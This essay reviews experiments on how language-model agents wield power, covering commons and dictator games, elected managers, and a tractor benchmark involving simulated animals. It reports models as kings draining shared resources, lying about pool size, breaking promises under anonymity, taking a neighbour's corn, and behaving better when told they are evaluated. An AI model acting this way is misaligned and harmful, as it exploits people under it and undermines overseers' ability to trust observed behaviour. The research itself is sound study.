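No published experiment seems to have given AI agents power over real people that the agents had reason to think was permanent. Researchers have instead given agents a fixed advantage over other agents, or over simulated animals, for the length of a game. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the result. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, found that language models in the dictator's role often strongly preferred a fair division. They also found that the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task, significantly changed what the models did.

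Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested whether fairness lasts over a longer relationship. Four copies of one model share a pool of 120 dollars for up to 12 rounds. Each copy earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what is left in the pool. The remainder then doubles, up to the original 120 dollars. In some games all four copies are equals. In others, three "peasants" choose first, and then a "king" sees what they took and may take any amount of the rest.

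Restraint earns far more over the whole game. If all four players take 15, they leave 60, which doubles back to 120, and each earns 20 a round, or 240 in total. A king whose peasants have taken 15 each could instead take the remaining 75, but would earn 25 only once and empty the pool.

When the agents were equals, five of the six models that Borah reports in most detail kept the pool going for all 12 rounds every time. With a king, only GPT-4o always did so, and four of the six never did. GPT-4o mini's kings took 96 per cent of what the peasants had left, so the pool lasted one round on average. Across all eleven models, the share of runs that reached the twelfth round fell by 72.7 per cent with a king, by 34.5 per cent with a "boss" who could take no more than 30, and by 87.3 per cent with a king who could also lie about the size of the pool.

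Olson's stationary bandit would have held back, since nobody could remove the king before the game ended. GPT-4o and o3 behaved this way in the runs that lasted. Their kings took little in the early rounds and a large share in the last one, as Olson would expect of a ruler about to leave. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the other kings' greed, since GPT-4o mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 separate test questions and then ruined the pool in the game. However, several of the models are old, and Borah ran each game only five times per model. The newer models also varied in their restraint, and Gemini 3.1 Flash matched GPT-4o's perfect record in the game with an ordinary king.

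Secure authority did better in a game by Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*. Five agents could each put up to 20 tokens a round into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent before they shared it equally. A manager could spend tokens to punish or reward the others. Grok 3 contributed in 16 per cent of its turns without a manager and in every turn with one. Fixed managers raised contributions most, followed by elected and then rotating managers. A harsh manager might also have raised contributions, so these results do not show that secure managers treated anyone better.

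Elections hardly restrained the managers. Groups of a single model never replaced one in 27 elections, and mixed-model groups did so only 8.3 per cent of the time. Keeping a manager who gets results may be reasonable, but copies of one system may be a poor check on each other. Openness did some good, since most models broke more of their promises when the game made punishment anonymous. Even GPT-4o's rate rose from 0 to 2.4 per cent.

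In tests by Cassel and colleagues, AI agents were kinder to subagents they managed than to peers, at least in words. In one test, a manager assigned part of a job to a subagent, which received abusive comments on its code. Claude, Gemini and GPT models comforted the subagent in 43 per cent of sessions, compared with 14 per cent when the agent in difficulty was a peer. But none of the five models tested filed a complaint about the abuser in more than 10 per cent of its trials, although a complaint might have stopped the abuse.

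An advantage in skill can cause harm even without formal power. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), AI agents bargained for consumers and sellers, and users with less capable agents lost significant sums to stronger agents.

### Animals in the path of a tractor

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested the case closest to Hume's creatures who cannot resist. Nine language models each ran a pair of simulated tractors harvesting corn. When an animal stood in the way, the tractor stopped and the model chose whether to drive over it, which used no extra fuel, or go round it, which usually used 2 units. The tractors had fuel to spare. Driving over a rock used 10 units, and every model avoided almost all the rocks, so the models evidently understood the choice.

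Under one briefing, the models learned that the crew's score depended on crops, teamwork and "morality", which the briefing did not define. The other briefing left morality out. Neither mentioned animals. Eight models gave usable results under both:

| Model | Animals driven over when morality counted | Animals driven over when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
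| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Under the first briefing, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that a pig is a living creature and that a moral agent would go round it. Under the second, it called the pig "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free". This result gives some support to both sides of the argument about training. A single undefined word led most of the models to spare animals that nobody had asked them to protect, so they had learned something about cruelty beyond their instructions. Without the word, that learning had almost no effect on what they did.

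The word's effect was also easy to weaken. When the moral briefing included four extra lines about how the tractor worked, the share of animals that Claude Sonnet 5 drove over rose from about 3 to 18 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's share rose from 4 to 39 per cent. An unrelated passage of the same length had no such effect. Some models also drove over more animals when a detour used more fuel. Sonnet 5 drove over 17 per cent of the animals when the detour used 1 unit of fuel and 38.7 per cent when it used 8. Even when going round used no extra fuel, some models still drove over animals. All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, which suggests that they were partly protecting the farmer's property.

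Every model also took corn from the neighbour's field, and the moral briefing did not significantly change how much. The game required a model to make a choice at each animal, but never prompted it to consider whether taking the corn was right. Powerful AI agents could likewise harm the people under them in ways that no prompt points out.

Many models described the task as a game, and running over an imaginary opossum hurts nobody, so Brazilek and colleagues may have overstated how badly the models would treat real animals. They also checked whether the merciful models had guessed what the test was for. When the briefing said that the shift was an evaluation, Sonnet 5's rate fell from 19 to 10 per cent, while Haiku 4.5's hardly changed. When it said that the treatment of animals counted towards the score, both fell below 1 per cent. These drops could mean that the models spared animals because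 they were being judged, as a master might put away his whip when a magistrate visited.
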